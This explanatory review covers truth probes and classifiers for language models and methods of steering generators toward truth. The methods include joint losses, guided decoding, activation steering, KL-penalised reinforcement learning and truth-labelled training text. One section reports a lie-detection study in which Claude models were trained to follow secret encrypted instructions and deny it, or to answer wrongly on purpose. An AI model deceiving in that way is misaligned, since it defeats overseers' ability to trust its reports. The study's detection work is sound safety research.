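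This work doesn't test whether the new probe detects truth or the assistant's usual answer. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect lies, which they define as statements that contradict what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They therefore removed every question that the model answered incorrectly in its normal assistant role. Truth and the assistant's usual answer agree on every remaining question, so the results don't show how the probe would score a mistake that the model makes consistently. Developers need to know this if they want a generator to be truthful as well as honest.

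### What a reliable author would write

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest why a generator would represent something close to truth. They build on the idea that a generator predicts text better if it infers how reliable the text is. Reliable authors know about different things, but their texts share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a generator can treat these authors as one group. Joshi and colleagues call these shared features a truthful persona. If they are right, a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting signs of a reliable author.

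Joshi and colleagues support the hypothesis with two observations about Alpaca, an early chat model. They trained probes to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using only its activations on the question. The best layer reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, clearly above guessing. These probes can't have relied on the answer, because the model hadn't written it yet. The researchers suggest that the probes picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Probes that used activations from the end of the finished answer did only slightly better, so even a probe applied to answers may get much of its accuracy from the question.

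They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to people. Training on false answers lowered the automatic judge's figure to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. Neither can the facts learned in training, since they don't help with the test questions. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training changed which persona the model used.

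TruthfulQA has shortcuts that weaken this conclusion. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and fine-tuning may have partly taught Alpaca to deny whatever a question assumes. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training clearly lowered it, to 31%.

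The hypothesis also implies that a model can generalise truthfulness only if the truthful authors in its training data resemble one another. Joshi and colleagues tested this with small models trained from scratch on made-up arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. If these were addition and subtraction respectively, applying the operator to 3 and 2 would give a true answer of 5 and a false answer of 1. Every equation began with the name of the "agent" that had supposedly written it.

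In one version of the data, two agents nearly always used the true interpretation of every operator and a third nearly always used the false one. In the other version, each of the three agents was truthful about only two of the four operators, with little overlap between agents. Both versions also included new agents whose equations covered only three operators, and the researchers examined the model's predictions for these agents on the fourth.

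When the data contained consistently truthful agents, the model predicted true answers on the fourth operator for a new agent that had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for one that had been untruthful. Without such a group, it predicted false answers even for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in the training data used the false interpretation of that operator. The training data included true answers for every operator in both cases, but in the second, no group of consistently truthful agents connected them. This shows only that the mechanism can work, since real text is much messier and its authors are rarely labelled.

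If the persona hypothesis is right, a truth classifier should transfer to topics that reliable authors have written about accurately, including topics missing from the classifier's own training data. It should fail when reliable authors share a mistake. Joshi and colleagues also expect that models will not generalise to contexts for which their training data contain no true statements. That would seriously limit a classifier's use in settling open questions.

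### Political bias in reward models trained on facts

A reward model that detected only truth should not score either side of the death penalty debate higher. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) checked this by training reward models on factual statements and then using them to score political ones. They used four sources of facts: TruthfulQA, a set based on Wikipedia, a set of science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. For each source, they trained models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, repeating each five times with different splits of the data. To test for bias, they used 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length.

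In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received higher rewards on average, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. The bias varied a lot by topic. Fulay and colleagues' regression gave an overall lean of −0.050 (negative means left) and an adjustment for each topic. Labour unions had the largest adjustment to the left, at −0.182, and LGBTQ+ rights, renewable energy and immigration had smaller ones. The adjustments for the death penalty (+0.201) and taxation (+0.081) were large enough to reverse the overall lean, so right-leaning statements scored higher on those topics. Climate change had a strong adjustment to the left in ordinary reward models, which developers train on human preferences, but its adjustment was close to zero in the models trained on facts.

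Political claims in the factual datasets are unlikely to explain the bias. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, and the results above come from models trained without it. Differences in style could contribute. If false statements in the training data and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could penalise both for that reason. A simple model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar bias when trained on the 4,000 generated statements, but not on the other three sets, so style probably explains part of the result for that dataset and little of the results for the others.

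Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that the models may have learned during pre-training how politicised some issues are. The persona hypothesis suggests that if writers who get scientific and everyday facts right also tend to lean left on some topics in the pre-training text, a model that rewards signs of a reliable writer will also reward that writer's politics. This could explain why the bias differs between topics, but the experiments don't test it. Some of the left-leaning statements may also have been more accurate, since political statements often mix factual claims with values. Whatever the cause, a developer who rewarded a generator for apparent truth might also change its politics by accident.

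### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth classifiers have only two categories, and the activations of a sentence about an unknown city still have to go into one of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third. Write K for what the model learned in training and P(x | K) for the support that K gives to a statement x. With a threshold t, which they allow to differ between true and false:

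- True: P(x | K) ≥ t
- False: P(not x | K) ≥ t
- Neither: both are below t

This third category means that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, though the statement may be true or false. A two-way probe could in principle indicate this with a score near 0.5, but that score could also mean that the probe fails to detect information the model has.

To test whether probes handle these cases, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model should have any information about these. They ran six methods on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also let the two-way probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels. A statement counted as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one label. Even so, these probes frequently and confidently classified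 invented statements as true or false.

Their own method trains one probe for each of three categories, reads every token instead of only the last one, and combines the scores into probabilities. It classified statements better than the two-way probes and transferred better between datasets. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. On a measure where 1 means both lie on a single line and 2 means they are fully independent, they scored 1.93. A lower score along the "true" direction is therefore not necessarily evidence that a statement is false.

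The new probe could itself be detecting strange words, since every "neither" statement contains invented names. It might not recognise a model's ignorance about a real but obscure town. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest events from after a model's training as a more natural test. They also caution that the results may not hold for larger models.

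### Asking the model itself

A simpler way to classify a statement is to ask the model whether it is accurate. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, compared this with more complicated methods in five settings where Claude models give false answers. In one, Claude answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seems to intend harm. In another, the researchers trained it to follow secret encrypted instructions and deny doing so. The detectors could use unrelated data but not labelled examples from the five settings. This resembles the situation where a detector would be most useful, when nobody can check the answers.

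When the model read a transcript of its own answer and rated whether it contained anything inaccurate, the average AUROC was 0.82. The best detector reached 0.88 by putting the question to a version of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to admit deception, with a prompt that encouraged honesty. Steering the model's activations towards honesty before asking the question gave only 0.54. Asking a dishonest model about its own lies could work because training it to lie in one situation didn't reliably teach it to defend the lie when it saw the transcript in another.

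Linear truth probes did worse in the two settings where they were tried. Wang and colleagues stopped after those poor results, so there is no five-setting average to compare with 0.88. They caution that methods like probing might improve with more development. They also found a single feature inside Claude Haiku 3.5 that corresponded to "correct multiple-choice answer" and detected every lie in the multiple-choice setting. That feature does not represent truth in general. A detector based on a correlate of truth can be perfect in one setting but be useless or produce many false positives in another.

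Asking a model whether a statement is true can also give biased results. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models tended to overuse one label when asked to classify statements. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, labelled too many statements "false". The model's answers will also repeat its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues, like von Klinski and colleagues, chose cases where the model had the right information and contradicted it, so an AUROC of 0.88 measures how well a detector finds lies and gives little evidence of how well it finds honest errors.

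### Do larger models solve the problem?

A common reply to these failures is that small models may lack a clear representation of truth, and that probes will transfer better as models improve. In support of this, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well on Llama 3.3 70B. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested no model above about 14 billion parameters, and Levinstein and Herrmann's model dates from early 2023, so their negative results may be partly out of date.

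However, model size alone is not enough. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, and none passed all three tests. The political bias that Fulay and colleagues measured usually increased with size, though their largest model was small by current standards. *Did you lie?* reported lower accuracy for Kimi K2.6 than for the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

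Results also differ between models for reasons that nobody has isolated. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Haiku 3.5 using data and settings from an earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had reported an AUROC of 0.964 on Llama 3.3 70B. The Haiku probe scored 0.696, or 0.816 at best after they changed the layer and other settings. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Haiku 3.5, and the two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of size.

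The best evidence comes from comparing probes on the same model. Von Klinski and colleagues greatly improved a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, mostly by changing the data they trained the probe on. The larger model apparently contained a usable signal, but a probe trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish words largely missed it.

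## Where in a generative model can the truth score act?

Developers can use a truth score while they train a generator or while they run it. During training, they can add the classifier's loss to the text-prediction loss or use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. While the generator runs, they can use the score to change the probability of each token, choose among finished answers, or shift the generator's activations along a truth direction. In theory, reweighting tokens and training on a reward can produce the same distribution of answers.

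### Adding a truth loss to the text loss

The most literal way to build a classifier into a generator is to train one network to do both jobs:

L = L_text + λ · L_truth

L_text is the usual next-token loss, L_truth is the classifier's loss on labelled statements, and λ sets the balance between them. The two tasks share nearly all of the network, but each has its own final layer, or head. The text head turns the last activations into next-token probabilities, and the truth head turns them into a truth score. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) trained a combined generator and classifier with a loss of this form, although it was used to prevent toxic, contradictory and repetitive text rather than falsehoods. Training alternated between batches of ordinary text and batches of labelled text, and both adjusted the shared layers.

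L_truth rewards the shared layers for representing truth more clearly, but it doesn't reward the text head for using that information. In the mirror example, the lowest possible text loss was 0.61, which the generator reached by giving "bad luck" a probability of 70%. A truth head can learn to score "bad luck" near 0 and "broken glass" near 1, which brings L_truth close to 0 and leaves the total loss at about 0.61. Moving the generator to an even split would raise L_text to 0.69 without changing L_truth, because L_truth doesn't depend on how often the generator writes each sentence. For any λ, then, the total loss is lowest when the generator still produces the superstition 70% of the time and the truth head correctly labels it false.

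This argument depends on the network being large enough to do both jobs well. If it isn't, lowering one loss can raise the other. Arora and colleagues did find that text prediction sometimes got slightly worse. A clearer representation of truth might also change how a generator answers questions unlike any in its training text, but the loss doesn't require this.

The classifier benefits more reliably from training the shared layers. Arora and colleagues had their model, Director, reply to toxic messages, and a separate classifier judged whether the replies were safe. 77.5% were safe when they trained only the new head and froze the rest of the network, compared with 90.3% when the classification loss could also change the shared layers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports a similar but smaller gain. On Llama 3.3 70B, a plain probe had an AUROC of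 0.87, and training some extra weights in the layers below it raised this to 0.90. The researchers wanted to improve the detector without changing the generator, so they added a penalty for changes to the generator's text predictions.

### Conditioning on truth

To change what the generator writes, developers have to connect the score to its output. Bayes' rule gives a natural target. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the generator gives answer y to question x, and c(x, y) for the classifier's probability that the answer is true. The distribution of answers, given that the answer is true, is

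p(y | x, true) = p(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y | x) · c(x, y) over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a generator has three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | Generator's probability | Truth score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

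The products add up to 0.41. If the scores are accurate, this is also the chance that the original generator answers truthfully. Reweighting raises it to 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.8, or about 0.76.

Suppose A is a popular misconception and the classifier wrongly gives it a score of 0.9, when the real chance that A is true is still 0.1. The products become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.08, and the new probabilities are 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09, almost the same as before. The real chance of a true answer is still about 0.41. But the classifier's own average score is 0.89, so a developer who relied on it would think the generator's answers were much more likely to be true than they are.

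Calibration matters here too. The badly calibrated classifier from earlier, which scores true statements 0.52 and false ones 0.51, would raise the mirror generator's probability of "broken glass" only from 30% to 30.4%. Bayes' rule also boosts a useless truth as much as a useful one with the same score. In the three-answer example, an answer such as "No comment", with a score of 1, would become about 2.4 times (1/0.41) as probable.

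### Reweighting tokens

A generator can't list every possible answer and reweight the list, because the number of answers grows exponentially with length. Guided decoding instead applies the rule to one token at a time. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a classifier-guided branch in which the classifier can be a reward model, another pre-trained model or an outside service. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write the rule for any property a, such as formality:

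p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(a | text so far + next token)

A separate classifier supplies the last factor by predicting, from unfinished text, whether the finished text will have the property. Yang and Klein tested this on poetry, among other tasks. Given the first line of a Shakespearean couplet, a generator had to write a second line that had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence. GPT-2 alone never succeeded in 154 attempts, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and the guided version succeeded 44% of the time. The guidance also affected words before the rhyme. In one couplet, the guided generator wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

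The classifier has to read every candidate token separately, which is slow, so Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used a faster method. They trained a small language model on texts that began with a label, such as "positive" or "negative". At each step, they ran it once with each label and applied Bayes' rule to the resulting token probabilities, which classified the whole vocabulary in two runs. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the large generator alone and 3.116 for an earlier method that repeatedly adjusted the generator's activations.

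GeDi is also an exception to the argument about joint losses. Its classifier calculates the class from the model's own token probabilities rather than from a separate head, so a classification loss changes those probabilities directly. Krause and colleagues found that adding this loss made the small model classify better and its text match the label more often, but made it worse at predicting text.

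Director needs only one network. Its classifier head gives a score to every token in the vocabulary at once, and the two heads combine as

p(token) ∝ p_text(token) · c(token)^γ

Setting γ to 0 gives the text head's ordinary predictions, and larger values give the classifier more influence. Arora and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives on their safety task.

| Method | Safe replies | Seconds per reply |
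|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Separate classifier picks a finished reply | 74.6% | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.32 |

Director's replies were about as good as the original generator's in a test of ordinary conversation. When people compared 150 pairs of replies to toxic messages, they judged 107 of Director's replies safe and 54 of the original generator's. Arora and colleagues note that Director's replies could be more generic and less connected to the message. A truthfulness version might have a similar problem, since generic statements are rarely false.

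Results this good may not carry over to truth, because toxicity and contradiction are mostly visible in the conversation itself, whereas checking a fact requires knowledge of the world. Training the head on truth is also difficult in practice because a labelled sentence labels only the tokens it contains. Labelling "Einstein was born in Munich" false lowers the head's score for "Munich" but gives no information about "Ulm". Arora and colleagues partly addressed this by pushing the scores of all unlabelled tokens towards 0.5, which raised the share of safe replies to 93.3%.

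### Scoring unfinished sentences

An unfinished sentence is neither true nor false, so its score has to measure something else. In FUDGE, the score is the probability that the finished text will have the desired property, as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a generator has written "Breaking a mirror" and is equally likely to continue with "brings" or "leaves". If it would finish the sentence truthfully 20% of the time after "brings" and 90% of the time after "leaves", the scores are 0.2 and 0.9. Weighting the two words by these scores lowers the probability of "brings" from 50% to 18%.

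To learn such scores, Yang and Klein cut each training text off at every position and gave each shortened text the label of the full text. If 20% of the labelled texts that begin "Breaking a mirror brings" are true, the classifier learns a score of about 0.2 for that opening. This score is right only if the endings in the training data resemble those the generator would write. For the poetry task, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2. They could check metre and rhyme automatically, but checking the truth of 10 million statements would take far more work.

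Using a classifier trained only on finished texts is easier but risky. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained this way may give unfinished texts any score. It could, for instance, fit the training data perfectly by giving the correct score to every finished text and 0 to every unfinished one, but the generator would then receive no guidance until the last token. They recommend training explicitly on unfinished texts, and their version of this approach performed about as well as reinforcement learning on three text-generation datasets, with less computation.

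Another option is to score an unfinished text by its best possible ending, as *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes. "Breaking a mirror brings" would get a high score because it could end with "a mess to clean up". The generator could safely write "brings" as long as the classifier prevented "bad luck" at the next step. With an imperfect classifier, this gives the generator more chances to go wrong than the average-based score, which would have avoided most sentences that could turn out false earlier on.

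The end of a sentence can also change whether the whole sentence is true. "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" is false, but adding "according to an old superstition" makes it true. Guided decoding would probably have blocked the opening, and the true sentence with it. A system could instead write ahead and return to an earlier point if the text turns out badly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a theoretical study of this kind of backtracking, notes that it is hard to decide when and how often to go back, and that an earlier method relied on several ad hoc settings to decide this.

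### Choosing among finished answers

Scoring only finished answers avoids these problems. The simplest method that follows Bayes' rule is rejection sampling. The generator writes an answer y, and the system keeps it with probability c(x, y); otherwise, the generator tries again. The chance of writing and keeping y on a given try is p(y | x) · c(x, y), so the kept answers have exactly the distribution in the table above. In that example, the generator would need 1/0.41, or about 2.4, tries on average.

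Best-of-n selection is more common. The generator writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With the original scores in the three-answer example, it returns B whenever B appears at least once, C if only A and C appear, and A only if all n answers are A. The chance of a true answer is about 0.79 for n = 4 and 0.89 for n = 10. The system uses only the ranking of the scores, so calibration doesn't matter, but a tiny scoring error that changes the ranking can make a true answer much less likely. If the classifier wrongly gave A a score of 0.91, just above B's 0.9, the best of ten answers would almost always be A, and the chance of a true answer would fall to 0.10. Under rejection sampling, the same error would leave it at about 0.40.

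Selection also can't pick an answer that the generator never writes. In *Inside-Out* (2025), models answered each factual question many times from memory, and a probe on their activations picked one of the answers. This gave an average relative improvement of 12%. According to the paper, a further gain of 40% was possible in principle, but the models hardly ever wrote the correct answers needed for it. On other questions, the models did write a correct answer but the probe failed to pick it, perhaps because it was only a guess.

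### Shifting activations

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to change a generator's activations rather than to score its outputs. They found that probes on LLaMA 7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA than the model's own answers, which suggested that the model contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. (It is unrelated to the text and truth heads above.) The best probe was 83.3% accurate on held-out examples, while many others did no better than chance. They chose the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model generated, added this to each head's activations:

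α · σ · θ

Here θ is a truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength of the intervention, usually 15. The shift is constant, so developers can store it in the network's existing parameters and run the generator with no extra computation.

On Alpaca, the intervention raised the main TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. The difference-of-means direction again worked better than a logistic probe's weights. On LLaMA 7B, it raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to 34.8% and a random direction to 31.2%. The directions learned from TruthfulQA also improved LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other question sets.

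This method, known as activation steering, doesn't follow Bayes' rule. It adds the same shift whether the generator is about to write something true or something false, and it can make answers more evasive. On the chat model Vicuna, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the published scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. When Li and colleagues increased the strength of the shift further, the answer "I have no comment" became more common.

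Steering can have other side effects. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to rely on a document in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models stayed fluent, did about as well on general benchmarks and still answered correctly without a document. However, they became more easily misled by irrelevant or false documents, which standard tests would have missed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also found systematic effects on behaviours that the researchers weren't trying to change.

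The right strength may also vary between inputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) cites work that adapts the strength to the context and improves truthfulness without reducing accuracy on other tasks. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes calculating the least disruptive change that moves the activations a given amount in the chosen direction.

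### Using the score as a reward

The objective in reinforcement learning is the average reward r minus β times the KL penalty. For a new generator π and the original generator π₀, this is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sums run over all possible answers to a question. To find the best π, define a distribution π* by

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

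r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*. With a reward of 1 for "broken glass", 0 for "bad luck" and β = 0.5, the formula for π* gives the optimum near 76% in the earlier mirror example.

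If the reward is the logarithm of the truth score, r = log c, and β = 1, then the optimum is π₀(y) · c(y) / Z, because exp(log c) = c. This is the same distribution that Bayes' rule gave. Training on this reward would change the generator's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.15, 0.66 and 0.20.

For other values of β, the optimum multiplies π₀ by c^(1/β). Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares the scores and raises the chance of a true answer in the example from 0.76 to 0.86, while doubling β from 1 to 2 lowers the chance to 0.61. The exponent γ in Director has the same role as 1/β, but for individual tokens. Using c itself as the reward, instead of its logarithm, corrects the model much less. With β = 1 it would raise the chance only to 0.56, and it could never completely rule out an answer that the classifier gave a score of 0.

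Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out this connection for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a recent version of the proof and notes that the result was already known in control theory. Korbak and colleagues use the connection to separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Rejection sampling reaches the target by discarding answers, while reinforcement learning approximates it by changing the generator's parameters. If the classifier scores a misconception as true, the target is wrong, and switching methods won't correct it.

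They also explain why the KL penalty is necessary even with a perfect classifier. Without it, the best policy puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, however unnatural or repetitive they are. A truthful generator should still be able to express the same fact in many ways.

Real systems match this theory only approximately. Reinforcement learning may stop well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a set limit. Guided decoding matches the target only if its scores for unfinished texts are right. Rashid and colleagues show that even their corrected version isn't equivalent to any single generator trained by reinforcement learning, because the effective target changes with the length of the text.

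### Costs and recent tests

The methods are easiest to compare by when the developer pays for them.

| Method | Cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loss | Extra training and labelled data | Slightly worse text prediction, with no guaranteed change in what the generator writes |
| Reweighting tokens | Labels for unfinished texts, plus anything from almost no extra computation (Director) to one classifier run per candidate token (FUDGE) | Generic text, and errors from misjudged openings |
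| Best of n | n answers instead of one | Amplifies small ranking errors |
| Activation steering | A few hundred labelled examples, with almost no extra computation | Evasive answers and changes to unrelated behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning | Expensive training, with no extra computation afterwards | Less varied text, and a generator that may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes |

Most of the large gains come from tests on models that were not very truthful to begin with. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested whether the gains hold up on chat models. Llama 3 8B gave true and informative answers to 61.1% of the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Adding a small network trained to adjust the token probabilities lowered this to 59.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same adjustment had appeared to add 7.5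 points when its training data overlapped with the test and a single language model judged the answers.

Sun also tried activation steering on 100 of the questions. The best setting scored 56%, against 59% without steering, but a difference of three answers means very little. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's predictions, showed the trade-off between truth and usefulness more clearly. As Sun increased the method's strength, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93%, while the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%.

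These results are reason for caution about token-level methods in general, but they don't directly test a truth classifier, because none of the methods used a Director-style head trained on labelled facts. Sun also had to reimplement the older methods, and the judges disagreed widely. On the same questions, one judge scored the small network 1 point above the unmodified model, and another scored it 21 points below.

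Other recent work is more encouraging. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) guide a generator without training a classifier. Their method stores the contexts and next-token scores from as few as 10 annotated truthful examples. At each step, it finds stored contexts similar to the current text and adjusts the generator's predictions towards the stored scores. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than strong alternatives on four benchmarks with four models. It would be useful to test the method under Sun's controls, which include several judges and simple baselines.

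A developer considering a truth classifier for a chat model should compare it with the same model prompted to reason step by step before answering, which can be a strong baseline. Sun found that this prompt raised Llama 3 8B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 73.0%, with no classifier or labelled data, and also improved its scores on two other benchmarks. The same prompt helped Qwen2.5 7B on those two benchmarks but not on TruthfulQA, where the model already scored 76.1%.

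## Can truth labels be written into the training text?

Developers can also write truth labels into the training text. They put a mark before each passage to show whether it is true, false, mixed or unknown, and train the generator on the marked text with the ordinary prediction loss. To get true answers, they start the generator's input with the mark for "true". The generator needs no classifier while it runs, because it has learned p(y | x, true), the distribution defined earlier using Bayes' rule.

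In the mirror example, 70 of 100 texts continue with "bad luck" and 30 with "broken glass". Suppose people check ten of them, mark seven "false" and three "true", and leave the other 90 as "unknown". The loss is now lowest when the generator writes "broken glass" 100% of the time after a "true" mark and 30% of the time after an "unknown" mark. The generator also still learns from the false texts how superstitious people write.

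A topic that nobody has labelled is harder. If all 100 texts about mirrors are marked "unknown", the loss doesn't determine what the generator should write about mirrors after the mark for "true". The generator has to extend the mark's meaning from other topics, and it isn't obvious that it would do so correctly.

### Trott's proposal

Oleg Trott, a machine learning researcher, proposed marks like these on the forum LessWrong. He suggested labelling some of the internet's roughly one trillion words of text "true" or "false" and the rest "unknown", perhaps with a "mixed" label as well. The system would insert the "true" mark in the prompt and at every paragraph break.

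One reader doubted that anyone could produce enough labelled text, because AI companies need so much data that they use even poor data. Trott replied that he wanted only enough labels to teach the model the difference between right and wrong. He also assumed a learning algorithm that needs about as little data as a person does. Current training methods need far more.

Labelling even a thousandth of a trillion-word training text would mean checking a billion words. At five minutes per 100-word paragraph, this would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 people working for a year. A language model could do the job more cheaply, but the labels would then contain that model's mistakes.

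The same reader objected that individual tokens don't have truth values. Trott answered that people could label paragraphs or sentences instead. This is a good answer, and it avoids a problem with guided decoding because the label comes before the passage, so nothing has to score an unfinished sentence. The length of the passage still matters. If a paragraph makes six independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, about 26% of such paragraphs contain an error. Labelling those paragraphs "mixed" leaves fewer "true" examples, while labelling them "true" makes the label less reliable.

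Like a truth classifier, the generator could learn to associate the mark with something that merely goes with truth in the labelled text, a problem neither objection addresses. For example, if labellers mark encyclopaedia articles "true" and conspiracy posts "false", the generator can lower its loss by imitating an encyclopaedia's style after the "true" mark.

### Conditional training

Another reader told Trott that labelling the source and reliability of training data was a good idea but not a new one. *Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed changes to training data. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tested a method very close to Trott's, called conditional training. Automatic scorers rated each piece of training text, and the researchers put one mark before the pieces that scored well and another before those that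 scored badly. They trained small generators from scratch on this text, then prompted them with the "good" mark.

The researchers targeted toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke a style guide. Conditional training reduced the unwanted content up to tenfold, and the generators remained about as capable on other tasks. Truth was not a target, and a scorer could find most of the unwanted content from the text alone, as in Director's safety task. The experiment therefore shows that generators can learn to use marks, but not that they can learn one for truth.

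Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares marking the text throughout pre-training with marking only the last part. On prompts designed to provoke bad outputs, generators that had marks throughout always did better than those that had them only for the final 330 million tokens, and tended to do better than those that had them only for the final 1.6 billion. If truth marks work the same way, developers can't expect the full benefit from adding a small set of labelled text at the end.

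### Demski's truth layer

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed labelling who wrote a text instead of whether it is true. In his scheme, a generator learns a list of numbers for each author and more numbers for details such as the date. Training uses the real author's name where developers know it and infers the author from the text where they don't. Developers can then choose an author's numbers to generate text in that author's style, or mix several authors. Demski calls this layer the "dream machine".

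Further training would add a "truth machine", a new author whose numbers represent the most knowledgeable writer possible. If those numbers included a dimension for knowledge, developers could set it to its maximum. The new author would also practise imitating all the others, so it could draw on what the network had learned from them. A third layer would learn to be helpful, honest and harmless. Because the original authors would stay available, the system could still write convincing fiction or a superstitious character's speech, which truthfulness training might otherwise make worse.

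The proposal resembles the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, in which a generator represents reliable writers as a group, and it would have the same trouble with mistakes that reliable writers share. It could also increase hallucination. If someone asks, "How many fingers am I holding behind my back?", an all-knowing writer would give a number, so a generator that predicts this writer should also give a number, usually a wrong one. A better target would be a writer who knows exactly as much as the network does. A "true" label may cause a similar problem, since text that people label "true" probably states facts much more often than it admits ignorance. Demski didn't specify an architecture for the generative layer or a method of truth training.

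### Facts and reports in Scientist AI

The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who won the Turing Award in 2018, is its scientific director. The design is set apart by its treatment of doubtful claims, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Nobody has to decide whether each claim in the training text is true. Software rewrites the claim as a report that a particular source made it, and the report is true even if the claim is false. LawZero calls this step contextualization. The mirror superstition would look like this in the two forms:

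| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Factual | Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. |
| Communication act | A horoscope website stated on 3 May 2019: "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck." |

The training data would contain only the lower sentence. The upper one is a hypothesis, and the system has to estimate its probability. In the data, only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements take the factual form. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, with its source and date. This includes text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", and text that expresses a preference, such as "Red is the best color".

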